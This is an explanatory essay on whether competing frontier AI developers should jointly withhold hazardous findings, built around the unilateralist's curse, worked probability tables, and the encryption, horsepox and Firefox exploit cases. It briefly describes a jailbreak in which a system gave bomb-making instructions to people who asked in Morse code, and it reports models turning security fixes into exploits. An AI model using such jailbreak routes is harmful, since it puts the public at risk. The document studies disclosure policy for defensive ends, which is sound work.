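# Coordination among rival AI developers on withholding hazardous findings

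## What rival developers might withhold, and from whom

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, sometimes learn things while building and testing those models that would help a person do large-scale harm. They might find, for example, that a model can assist with weapons work or that a certain style of request gets past its safeguards. A developer can decide not to publish such a finding, but this achieves little if another company working on similar models with similar methods publishes it. This is why there is interest in competing developers coordinating to withhold the same findings at the same time.

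Leading AI developers founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit, in 2023 to work together on safety and security. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety and security information privately. Sharing a hazardous finding with rivals is probably easier to arrange than ensuring that none of them discloses it to anyone else.

A *hazardous finding* is a result, method, dataset or flaw whose spread would make large-scale harm easier. *Withholding* it means keeping it from the public, though rivals, outside evaluators or a government may still know about it. The effects of withholding depend largely on which of them do.

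### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *information hazard* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He excluded falsehoods because the ways they do damage are mostly obvious.

Several of the information hazards that Bostrom describes are relevant to AI developers. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can exist without specifics, since a well-prepared team may need no guidance beyond the general idea of a fission bomb. An attention hazard can arise even from information already available in libraries, because someone looking for a way to do harm has a vast number of options and gains a lot from learning which ones experts fear. So a developer that publishes the outline of a finding without the details addresses the data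 hazard but may leave the idea and attention hazards in place.

Bostrom pointed out that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. He gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His catalogue of information hazards also covers far more than AI companies worry about, including spoilers, and he did not try to weigh the harms of information against the benefits in it, so developers cannot derive a publication policy from it.

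### Five kinds of hazardous finding

A frontier developer might want to withhold roughly five kinds of information: capability results, test sets and elicitation methods, flaws in safeguards, dangerous scientific results, and training insights. One round of testing can produce several of these.

A capability result measures what a model can do. For example, a developer might find that its newest model gives a person with no laboratory training real help with a step in weapons work. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page uses the term "capabilities of concern" for abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, offensive cyberattacks, and model autonomy. Developers publish some results in these areas. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a subcommittee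 of the US House of Representatives that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. His source was a document that Anthropic had published. A full record of how the model completed the tasks would reveal much more to an attacker than the score, which gives little except a hint about where to look.

Testers measure a model's capabilities using a set of questions and a method for eliciting its best answers, and either can be hazardous. A test set on dangerous biology comes with an answer key, and a good answer key is a collection of correct instructions. An elicitation method gets a model to show more capability than it does under ordinary prompting, for instance by giving it extra tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area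 of mutual interest, where competitors gain by working together, but adds that methods for eliciting *more* dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice, because a tester must try hard to elicit a capability before ruling it out.

Flaws in safeguards are the most familiar kind of hazardous finding. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (requests worded so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse) and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data. The Singapore document describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. The case for telling competitors about such flaws is strong, because their models may have the same ones and their engineers cannot fix flaws they don't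 know about.

Developers can also use a model to produce a scientific result that is dangerous in itself, whatever safeguards the model has. The leading example in late 2026 concerned encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had told them of recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but they still wanted faster upgrades. One reason, the NSA said, is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

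Training insights differ from other hazardous findings because attackers can do little with them directly. If a team finds a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, any harm would come from every developer, careful or careless, having dangerous capabilities to safeguard sooner. Bostrom described a similar effect in military research. If a country cannot keep its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemy, faster research does not lengthen its lead and only hurries both sides towards more destructive wars. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that even reporting how much computing power a developer gives to models used internally for AI research might prompt a competitor to start racing if the figure jumps.

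### The audiences

A company can start by withholding a finding from its own employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which covers outside evaluators working inside a developer, assumes that they give their full private findings to "relevant staff" rather than to all employees. The number of employees who know a finding also matters to competitors because, as Bostrom noted, firms learn each other's methods by hiring each other's people.

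Outside evaluators need to see more than the public does to check a developer's findings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades disclosure from minimal, where the developer only makes assertions about its internal tests, to comprehensive, where it hands over full reports and transcripts of its attempts to break the model. Transcripts help evaluators catch faulty methods and misleading results, but they may also contain the information that makes a finding hazardous. The proposed remedies are redaction, non-disclosure agreements, and sending the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security.

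A developer may tell competitors about a finding through the Forum's private channel without telling the public. According to Meserole, many frontier developers already have voluntary arrangements to exchange information with the US government, including with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

How much the public knows about a withheld finding can vary considerably. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a range from complete silence, where nobody outside learns that a review took place, to detailed or continuous public reports. One intermediate option is an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers record each restriction in a public log, with the categories of material withheld and a date for reconsidering the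 decision. Readers of such a log know that there is a secret and roughly what it concerns, and by Bostrom's reasoning, attackers know this too. Whether readers are better off than if they suspected nothing depends on the finding.

Different groups were told different amounts about the encryption discoveries. The companies that disclosed them and the government knew about them, as did some other firms. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed and could not yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. The public learned that the discoveries existed but not which systems they affected, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted. A US official also declined to name the companies that had made the disclosures, according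 to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

Anthropic had handled another cryptographic finding differently only days before. The finding was a theoretical result about lattice cryptography, the family of methods behind some of the newer encryption standards. Matishak and Martin reported that Anthropic showed the result to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published it for others to scrutinise. The official quoted by Hindustan Times said that the NSA's warning concerned a separate discovery. Both findings were therefore withheld from the public for at least some time, but within one week the public got the lattice result in full and learned only that the other finding existed.

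### Hazard secrecy, trade secrecy and pausing

Companies keep secrets for money far more often than for safety. Bostrom also lists the intellectual property hazard, the risk that another firm obtains what yours knows and weakens your position. A useful test of a company's motive is whether it would tell a competitor. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak in confidence does good if the worry is that criminals will use it, but defeats the purpose if the worry is that the competitor will catch up.

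The test works well for jailbreaks but badly for training insights, because caution and competitive advantage are both reasons to tell no one about them. Companies already want to keep quiet about methods that put them ahead, so training insights are the easiest findings to withhold. For the same reason, outsiders can't judge how cautious a company is from the fact that it withholds them.

Written policies can make the motives for withholding even harder to distinguish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to publish information about a model's capabilities and risks while taking care to "minimize information hazards" and "to protect commercially sensitive information". A reader of a report redacted under that policy cannot tell which of the two reasons explains a given gap. The assessors asked for more detail on redaction criteria, set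 in advance, to reduce the company's discretion. Developers may also want to avoid embarrassment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that they may be reluctant to release stress-test results that point to inadequate safeguards. When a flaw is both hazardous and embarrassing, the company deciding whether to publish it has an interest in emphasizing the hazard.

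Sometimes a joint effort has both commercial and safety motives. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to share information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers without permission. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that US officials estimated this costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, and that the developers also warned of copied models without the limits that stop users from making a deadly pathogen. There is no reason to doubt that both concerns are sincere.

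Pausing a model's release differs from withholding a finding, because a company can hold back the model without holding back any information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require each firm to have safety reviews that may delay or suspend a model's deployment, but this requirement doesn't cover publishing what the reviewers found. A company can also release a model in stages openly. According to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon publicly and gave it first to trusted cybersecurity partners. Conversely, a company can sell a model to millions of people while keeping one test result about it private. A company that halts a release and explains why has disclosed part of a finding. Pausing also gives up revenue, whereas a company usually loses very little by keeping a test result private.

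### The firms

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum's *Publications* list, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, shows no later admissions. Meserole named the same six companies in June 2026 and said that all of them are party to the information-sharing agreement. Their fees fund the Forum, and their representatives sit on its board. The Forum's *Our mission* page bases the technical requirement for membership on its definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least twelve months. The Forum deliberately made this definition loose enough to include more than the one or two current leaders. Applicants must also document their safety practices and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three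 years.

Several important developers are outside this coordination, including xAI, Mistral in France, and the Chinese laboratories, among them DeepSeek. Elon Musk has folded xAI, the maker of Grok, into the AI unit of his rocket company SpaceX, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Hindustan Times noted that most Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. This matters especially for capability results, because anyone who has the model can repeat the test.

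Other groups have different members, and no group includes everyone who might come across a hazardous finding. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary AI accord on internal controls and outside audits, and officials met all six in December to discuss carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon, both Forum members, did not sign.

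Coordination is difficult even within the Forum. Suppose that testers at all six member firms discover, within the same few weeks, that a current model can guide a beginner through a step of weapons work that specialists had thought no beginner could do. Each firm can publish the finding without asking the others. Five conclude that publication would mostly help attackers, but the sixth concludes, in good faith, that defenders need to know. The firm most in favor of publishing then decides for all six, a pattern that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, and the other five cannot reverse that decision once the finding is online.

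## The unilateralist's curse: why the most optimistic firm decides

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account of the curse, a small mathematical model that resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, some estimate too high, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The winner therefore tends to overpay, even if the estimates are accurate on average. Firms deciding whether to publish a hazardous finding are in a similar position, except that firms in the model have no self-interest and want to publish only if publication does more good than harm overall.

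### The model

Suppose that N firms hold the same finding. Publishing it has a true value, V, which counts everyone's gains and losses and is the same whichever firm publishes. If V is negative, the finding should stay private. No firm knows V, so each makes an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. The errors are unbiased, so firms guess too high as often as too low, and independent, so knowing one firm's error doesn't help predict another's.

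When V is negative, a firm publishes wrongly if its error is large enough to push its estimate above zero. Call the chance of this p. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then p = 1 − F(−V). The finding stays private only if every firm avoids the mistake. One firm avoids it with probability 1 − p, and because the errors are independent, all N firms avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one firm publishes is therefore:

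P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As the number of firms grows, (1 − p)^N shrinks towards zero and publication becomes almost certain. This happens even if no firm is reckless or biased. Adding firms brings the average estimate closer to the truth but pushes the highest estimate further above it, and the firm with the highest estimate is the one that publishes.

### Six firms with one finding

If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a typical mistake is about as large as the harm itself. A single firm then publishes wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one firm publishes is about 50% with four firms and about 65% with six, the number in the Frontier Model Forum.

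These figures depend heavily on how bad the finding is. If V is −2, a single firm errs only about 2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of six firms errs is about 13%. So the curse matters most for findings that are moderately harmful, or whose harm is hard to judge. Six well-meaning firms are unlikely to publish something obviously catastrophic by mistake.

Firms can reduce the risk by all requiring more than a slightly positive estimate before they publish. To bring six firms back to the 16% error rate of a single firm, each must publish only when its estimate exceeds about +0.9. Firms can also vote. If four of the six must agree to publish, the chance of wrongly publishing falls to about 0.7%, because four firms would have to make the same large mistake at once.

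Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that the curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can veto a resolution that the other four support. Suppose that V is +1, so that the finding *should* be public, and that each of the six firms can veto its release. Each firm wrongly objects 16% of the time, so the group suppresses a useful finding about 65% of the time. AI companies would create this problem if they agreed to keep a shared finding private until all of them consented to its release.

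The model gives these error rates for the different rules:

| Rule for six firms | Harmful finding gets out (V = −1) | Useful finding stays private (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen firm decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Any firm may publish | 65% | under 0.01% |
| Any firm may publish, but only if its estimate exceeds +0.9 | 16% | 1% |
| Four of six must agree | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| All six average their estimates and publish if the result is positive | 0.7% | 0.7% |
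| Any firm may veto | under 0.01% | 65% |

Raising the bar to +0.9 blocks surprisingly few useful findings, because at least one of the six firms nearly always gives a useful finding an estimate above that level. The four-of-six rule favours secrecy, since a tied vote keeps the finding private. Averaging the estimates works best both for publishing useful findings and for withholding hazardous ones, but it requires the firms to report their estimates honestly.

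The figures also depend on every firm following the rule. If five firms raise their bar to +0.9 and the sixth does not, the chance of wrongful publication rises from 16% to 27%. If only one firm raises its bar, the chance is 59%, slightly below the original 65%. The pattern is similar for the pace of research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between laboratories and finds that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction of a common rule.

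Wrongly withholding a finding can do damage. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a team that in 2013 reported a new type of botulinum toxin which existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The team asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment existed. This limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The team had tried to act responsibly, but its caution delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it had thought.

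### Three remedies and what they would ask of a company

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a *principle of conformity* for people who are acting for the common good and could each take or block an action alone. Under it, each person should become less likely to do so, to the point where the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways to follow it: deliberating together, correcting one's own estimate, and deferring to the group.

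Deliberation means sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. For an AI company, this would mean showing competitors a finding before deciding whether to publish it. A company would accept this more readily for a jailbreak than for a training insight. The paper concedes that sharing the information may itself be the act in dispute, and that people often still disagree after a full briefing. A company could share only its reasons for worrying, but its competitors would then be less able to correct its judgment.

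A company can correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth, because they know that if they win, their estimate was probably too high. Similarly, a company can ask what publication would be worth *given that* it is the most enthusiastic of the six. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best bar for a case where harmful and useful findings are equally common and estimates are fairly noisy. It is 0.54 for two agents and about 1 for four. (These bars maximise the expected value over findings of all kinds, whereas the +0.9 above fixes the error rate for one harmful finding.)

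This requires a company to estimate how many others could publish the same finding and how unreliable its own judgment is. Its reviewers must also sometimes reject a paper they believe would do slightly more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could do the full calculation, since they rarely have neat numbers for the value of an action. But a company could still adopt a cruder rule, such as publishing a hazardous finding only when the benefits are clear rather than marginal.

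A company that defers to the group can keep its own opinion but cannot act on it alone. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". In the model, even letting the tallest person decide would work, because the group would then be no more biased than one individual, though few people would accept such a rule. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly.

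Scientists and journals have deferred to group procedures before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The suspension held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines. After two controversial papers in the early 2000s, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen submissions for information that was especially open to misuse, although they had no legal power to enforce the agreement.

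A binding vote would constrain an AI developer much more than deliberation would. A developer that lost a vote would have to stay silent even if it thought the public needed a warning, or accept publication of a finding it considered dangerous. Someone would also have to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations, one of which wants a vote on a climate project but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Letting that nation vote seems unfair to the four that will obey the result. An AI developer that voted on publication but ignored the votes it lost would raise the same problem.

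Restricting the vote to firms that hold the finding can also skew the result. A company that considered a line of research too dangerous to pursue would have no vote on publishing its results, leaving the decision to companies that thought the research worthwhile. The public has a strong claim to a say, but outsiders can't judge dangerous information without being told it, as the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes. The paper suggests that those who know the secret should imagine how informed outsiders would vote.

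An imagined vote is the easiest of these options for a company because it requires no contact with rivals. Its weakness is that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It still helps if the most enthusiastic company at least realises that it is unusually enthusiastic.

### How well the model fits AI companies

AI companies act partly out of self-interest. A company may publish a capability result because it attracts customers, or hide one because it embarrasses the company. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that self-interest creates a separate source of error, because what benefits the agent may harm everyone else. The curse persists when firms have selfish motives, but those motives can make it much weaker or stronger. Suppose each of the six firms also gains 0.5 from publishing, on the same scale as before. The chance that a finding with a true value of −1 is published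 rises from 65% to 89%. If each firm instead gains 0.5 from silence, the chance falls to 34%.

The curse should be weakest for findings that companies already want to keep secret, such as training insights. It should be stronger for capability results and jailbreaks, where the researchers who publish first get the credit. A firm might also knowingly break an agreed silence for commercial gain, which is a different problem from honest disagreement.

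The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and use many of the same tests, so they will often overlook the same danger. If their errors were perfectly correlated, six firms would behave like one and the chance of wrongful publication would be 16%. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two firms' errors, the chance would be about 45%, so the curse would be milder but still substantial.

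Correlated errors do more damage to the remedies. With the same correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least four of six firms wrongly vote to publish is about 7%, roughly ten times the figure for independent errors. A vote helps because voters make different mistakes, but the mistakes of six companies with similar staff and tests differ less than those of six strangers would. This is a reason to include outside evaluators or biosecurity specialists in the decision, even though they can't publish the finding themselves.

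Another challenge to the model is that its firms act on their own estimates and infer nothing from what the others do. A more thoughtful firm would notice that its decision matters only if nobody else publishes. If five capable rivals have the finding and have all stayed silent, they probably had reasons, so the sixth firm should doubt its own enthusiasm for publishing. But if every firm reasons this way and stays silent whatever it thinks, silence is no longer evidence of anyone's opinion, and each firm again has only its own judgment to rely on.

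Game theorists resolve this circle by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. Suppose that a finding is equally likely to be harmful or useful, that mistakes in either direction are equally bad, and that each of six firms gets a private indication that is right 75% of the time. If each firm follows its indication, a harmful finding gets published 82% of the time. In equilibrium, a firm with a favorable indication publishes only about 36% of the time. A harmful finding then gets published 43% of the time, and a useful one stays private 15% of the time.

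As more firms are added to this version, the chance of wrongful publication levels off at around 42% instead of approaching certainty. The word "curse" is therefore too strong for agents who think carefully about what others' silence means, and Bostrom and colleagues make the same point in their discussion of bidding. But careful inference is still much worse than a vote. If publication requires four favorable indications out of six, a harmful finding is published only about 4% of the time, while a useful one stays private 17% of the time, nearly the same as before.

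AI companies would also find it hard to interpret each other's silence. A rival may have kept quiet because it judged the finding dangerous, because it wanted a commercial advantage, or because it hasn't made the discovery yet. Only the first of these is evidence against publishing, so companies that want to learn from each other's restraint need some way to distinguish it from silence for other reasons.

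### The defence of acting alone

The most serious objection to the principle of conformity is that many people who are now admired acted against the judgment of their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of a nuclear attack as a false alarm, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The essay argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the risk of lost promotions and lawsuits, and that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress.

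Bostrom and colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that it was not clear that following the principle would have done more good than harm historically. In the 2013 working paper, they admitted that it seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church, which they called "embarrassing". But they added that Galileo's case may not fit the model, since it is unclear that everyone involved cared only about the common good.

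"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several possible explanations for why lone actors who defied their peers seem to have done good in the past. People may remember the ones who succeeded and forget the ones who failed. Humanity may also have been lucky. If every defiant scientist was in effect making the same bet that new knowledge would be beneficial, one lucky outcome could explain a long run of successes. The most practically important explanation is that people may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If those other pressures still exist, removing the curse could make matters worse.

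At AI companies, the pressure to publish or stay silent depends on the finding. For training insights, a norm against publishing unilaterally would mostly reinforce commercial secrecy. An academic-minded researcher who has found a striking jailbreak and wants to be first is under less pressure to stay silent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the curse may be worse in modern science than it once was, because scientists now win honors for originality.

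*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* does make an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it accepts that caution is warranted. But it claims that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. That seems too confident, because people may all agree that weapons are dangerous and still disagree about whether a particular test result helps anyone build one.

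The 2013 paper raises another objection that is especially relevant to competing companies. A principle that helps group members act together also helps groups that society would prefer to keep divided. The paper's example is a cartel of mafia bosses, which does less harm if each boss is ready to walk out. The paper also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably opposed leaking them, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have stayed quiet.

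"The Unilateralist's Curse" answers this objection by widening the group to include the public, many of whom would have wanted the leak. The same answer applies to an employee who knows that six AI companies are all hiding evidence that their products are unsafe. The companies would vote for silence, but the decision should not be theirs alone. Conformity among firms is much easier to defend when the secret is a set of instructions for causing harm than when it is evidence about the firms' own conduct, though a single test report can contain both.

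In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016), then at Oxford University, accepted the mathematics but asked when it matters. He argued that societies have built institutions that cope with individual errors. In his example, a researcher who uses a computer to find a promising malaria drug but sees signs of possible side effects should probably pass the drug on anyway, because many later stages of testing exist to catch them. Similarly, entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that most people think worthless, and usually the only harm is a failed business.

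Armstrong thought the curse deserves attention in three situations: small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He said that future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would combine all three. Because extreme harms are rare, experts have little data and must rely on their own models, so their estimates vary more. In the six-firm example, doubling the standard deviation of the errors raises the chance of wrongful publication from 65% to 89%.

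His drug example also suggests a test for disclosing AI findings, which is whether anyone can correct a mistaken decision later. If a company reports a jailbreak privately to another developer, engineers there can check the claim and fix the flaw, so a mistaken report does little damage. If it posts working instructions online, no one can correct the decision afterward. The curse is therefore a much stronger reason for caution about public posting than about private reports.

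### Horsepox

The best-known real case comes from biology, and it is still hard to say whether it was wrong to publish. In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Horsepox does not cause disease in humans, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease eradicated decades earlier. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, reports that two leading journals rejected the team's paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018. Whatever the reasons for those rejections, they could not keep the method private, because the team needed only one journal to accept the paper.

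Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, he imagines 100 scientists who each decide in good faith whether making the virus would benefit humanity. The virus is not made only if all 100 independently decide against it. With the model's numbers, each scientist errs only about 2% of the time if the true value is −2. Even then, the chance that at least one makes the virus is about 90%.

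Whether Evans's team made this mistake depends on the true value of publishing, which experts disagreed about. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argued that the team's paper made it technically easier to create smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. Thiel (2018), in *Synthetic viruses*, thought that the paper made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* took a position in between, saying that the information would help highly experienced people with bad intentions but that they might need further research, time and money to apply it to smallpox.

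Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce defended their decision in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018). They wrote that skilled scientists could already work out the approach from published papers, and that the work still required advanced training and facilities that few people have. They also hoped that horsepox might serve as a safer smallpox vaccine. If they were right about how little the paper added, the true value of publishing it may have been close to zero or even positive, and publication may not have been an error. The curse is a claim about how often groups will go wrong over many decisions, so it can't establish that any particular lone publisher was mistaken.

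The horsepox case also departs from the model's assumption of altruism. Tonix, an American pharmaceutical company, paid for the work. KPBS (2018) reported that Tonix executive Seth Lederman wanted horsepox because it might lead to a new, safer vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had natural samples but, according to Lentzos, would not let the team use them commercially. Making the virus from scratch avoided that restriction. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for the vaccine weak and the business case weaker. The researchers may have sincerely wanted a better vaccine, but they and their sponsor also had reasons to proceed that Lewis's 100 impartial scientists would not have.

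Noyce and Evans wrote that their team informed the World Health Organization of its research interests, obtained approval from their institution, commissioned a legal review and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. A *PLOS* committee then reviewed the paper and concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. This looks a lot like deferring to existing institutions, one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

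Lentzos nevertheless saw the case as evidence that biology remains open to the curse. American rules on dangerous research did not require a review, because horsepox was not on the list of covered pathogens and the funding was private. She argued that even where those rules apply, they leave the decision mainly to individual researchers rather than to a group. The bodies that Evans's team consulted were judging one team's project, and another team could have received a different answer from different reviewers. An AI company that clears a paper with its own safety staff and a government agency would be in much the same position, since the other five firms would have had no say.

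## When one disclosure ends everyone's secrecy

The formula for the curse treats a finding as either private or public, but real disclosures are less clear-cut. A single publication makes everyone else's restraint pointless only if it is complete, so that readers need nothing more from the firms that kept quiet. Readers must also be able to use it without scarce resources, such as a well-equipped laboratory or an AI model that few people can get. And it must be irreversible, meaning nobody can take it back, or repair the weakness it exposes, before someone does harm with it.

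Working instructions for attacking software that nobody can update would meet all three conditions on the day they went online. Most hazardous findings fail at least one condition at first but may meet it later as the missing resource gets cheaper.

### What one publication gives away

The secret of the atomic bomb had many parts. Historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) lists nine discoveries that led to the bomb and notes that no single one showed how to build it. Physicists published five of them between 1934 and 1939 and withheld the other four, which were still worth hiding after the first five had appeared. AI findings often have several parts too. If one developer publishes its model's score on a test of dangerous biology, its rivals can still usefully withhold their answer keys and transcripts.

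The least complete kind of publication is an *existence disclosure*, which reveals that something is possible but not how. The American agencies made one about encryption in December 2026. It kept the details secret, but it created what Bostrom called an idea hazard and probably shortened the time until somebody else finds those details.

How much a partial disclosure reveals also depends on who reads it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that a cyberattacker must find a weakness and then design an exploit, which is a way to use it. A software maker that publishes a fix partly discloses the weakness, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. In the past this helped few attackers, because building the exploit took scarce expertise in reverse engineering. Anthropic reported that frontier models have largely removed that obstacle. Given 18 recent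 security fixes for the Firefox browser, its Claude Mythos Preview model built working exploits for 8 of them without human help.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has long treated the details of a flaw as hazardous even after fixing it. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes Mozilla's usual practice of keeping detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. This now protects users less, because readers can work out the missing details from the fixes, even though the fixes contain no more information than before. According to a summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page from October 2026, a freely downloadable model called GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

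Some findings are of little use without a frontier model. If a developer learns that its newest model can break into networks when given certain tools, a criminal who reads about the method still needs the model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic had given only around 40 organisations access to Mythos. Publishing a method for getting the most out of Mythos would have helped almost nobody else then. The method would have become hazardous once other companies offered comparable models with weaker controls.

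The need for a laboratory is a more lasting obstacle, but it is much more likely to stop a lone criminal than a state. The experiments that mattered for the atomic bomb required strong radioactive sources and unusual skill, so amateurs could not repeat them. But in 1939 physicists were worried about German scientists, who had laboratories and worked for a government on the edge of war.

Whether a disclosure can be reversed depends mostly on what it exposes. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can block a published jailbreak the next day, ban users, or withdraw the model. Developers lose these options when they publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, describes this loss as permanent, because users can remove the safeguards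 and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Disclosures about dangerous biology are similarly hard to reverse, because nobody can patch a pathogen and a vaccine may take years.

### How long a secret lasts when rivals can find it too

Secrecy can also fail without a leak, because rivals often reach the same finding on their own (*independent rediscovery*). Each rival then decides for itself whether to publish.

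Suppose that one firm holds a finding and stays silent, and that five rivals don't have it yet. Each rival reaches it after 12 months on average, with the waiting time following an exponential distribution, so a rival that hasn't found it yet has the same chance of finding it next month however long it has already been looking. A rival that reaches the finding publishes immediately with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays silent for good. After t years, a given rival has the finding with probability 1 − e^(−t) and has published it with probability 0.2(1 − e^(−t)). The chance that at least one of the five has published is therefore:

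P(t) = 1 − [1 − 0.2(1 − e^(−t))]^5

The chance that at least one of the five rivals discloses the finding is about 49% after one year and 61% after two. It never rises above 67% (1 − 0.8^5), because in the remaining third of cases all five find the same thing and decide to keep quiet.

The first rediscovery comes much sooner than the first publication. With five rivals looking, the first reaches the finding after 2.4 months on average, and the chance that at least one has it after a year is more than 99%. A firm will therefore probably lose its monopoly on a finding quickly, even though the public may not hear of it for a long time.

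Changing the inputs gives these chances that the finding is public:

| Case | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five rivals, 12 months on average, each publishes with probability 0.2 | 34% | 49% | 61% | 67% |
| The same, but rivals take 24 months on average | 20% | 34% | 49% | 67% |
| The same as the first case, but each publishes with probability 0.1 | 18% | 28% | 36% | 41% |

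An agreement between rival firms could make each of them less willing to publish a hazardous finding, which would lower the chance that it is ever published. No agreement can stop competitors from being good at research, and slower rediscovery would only delay publication.

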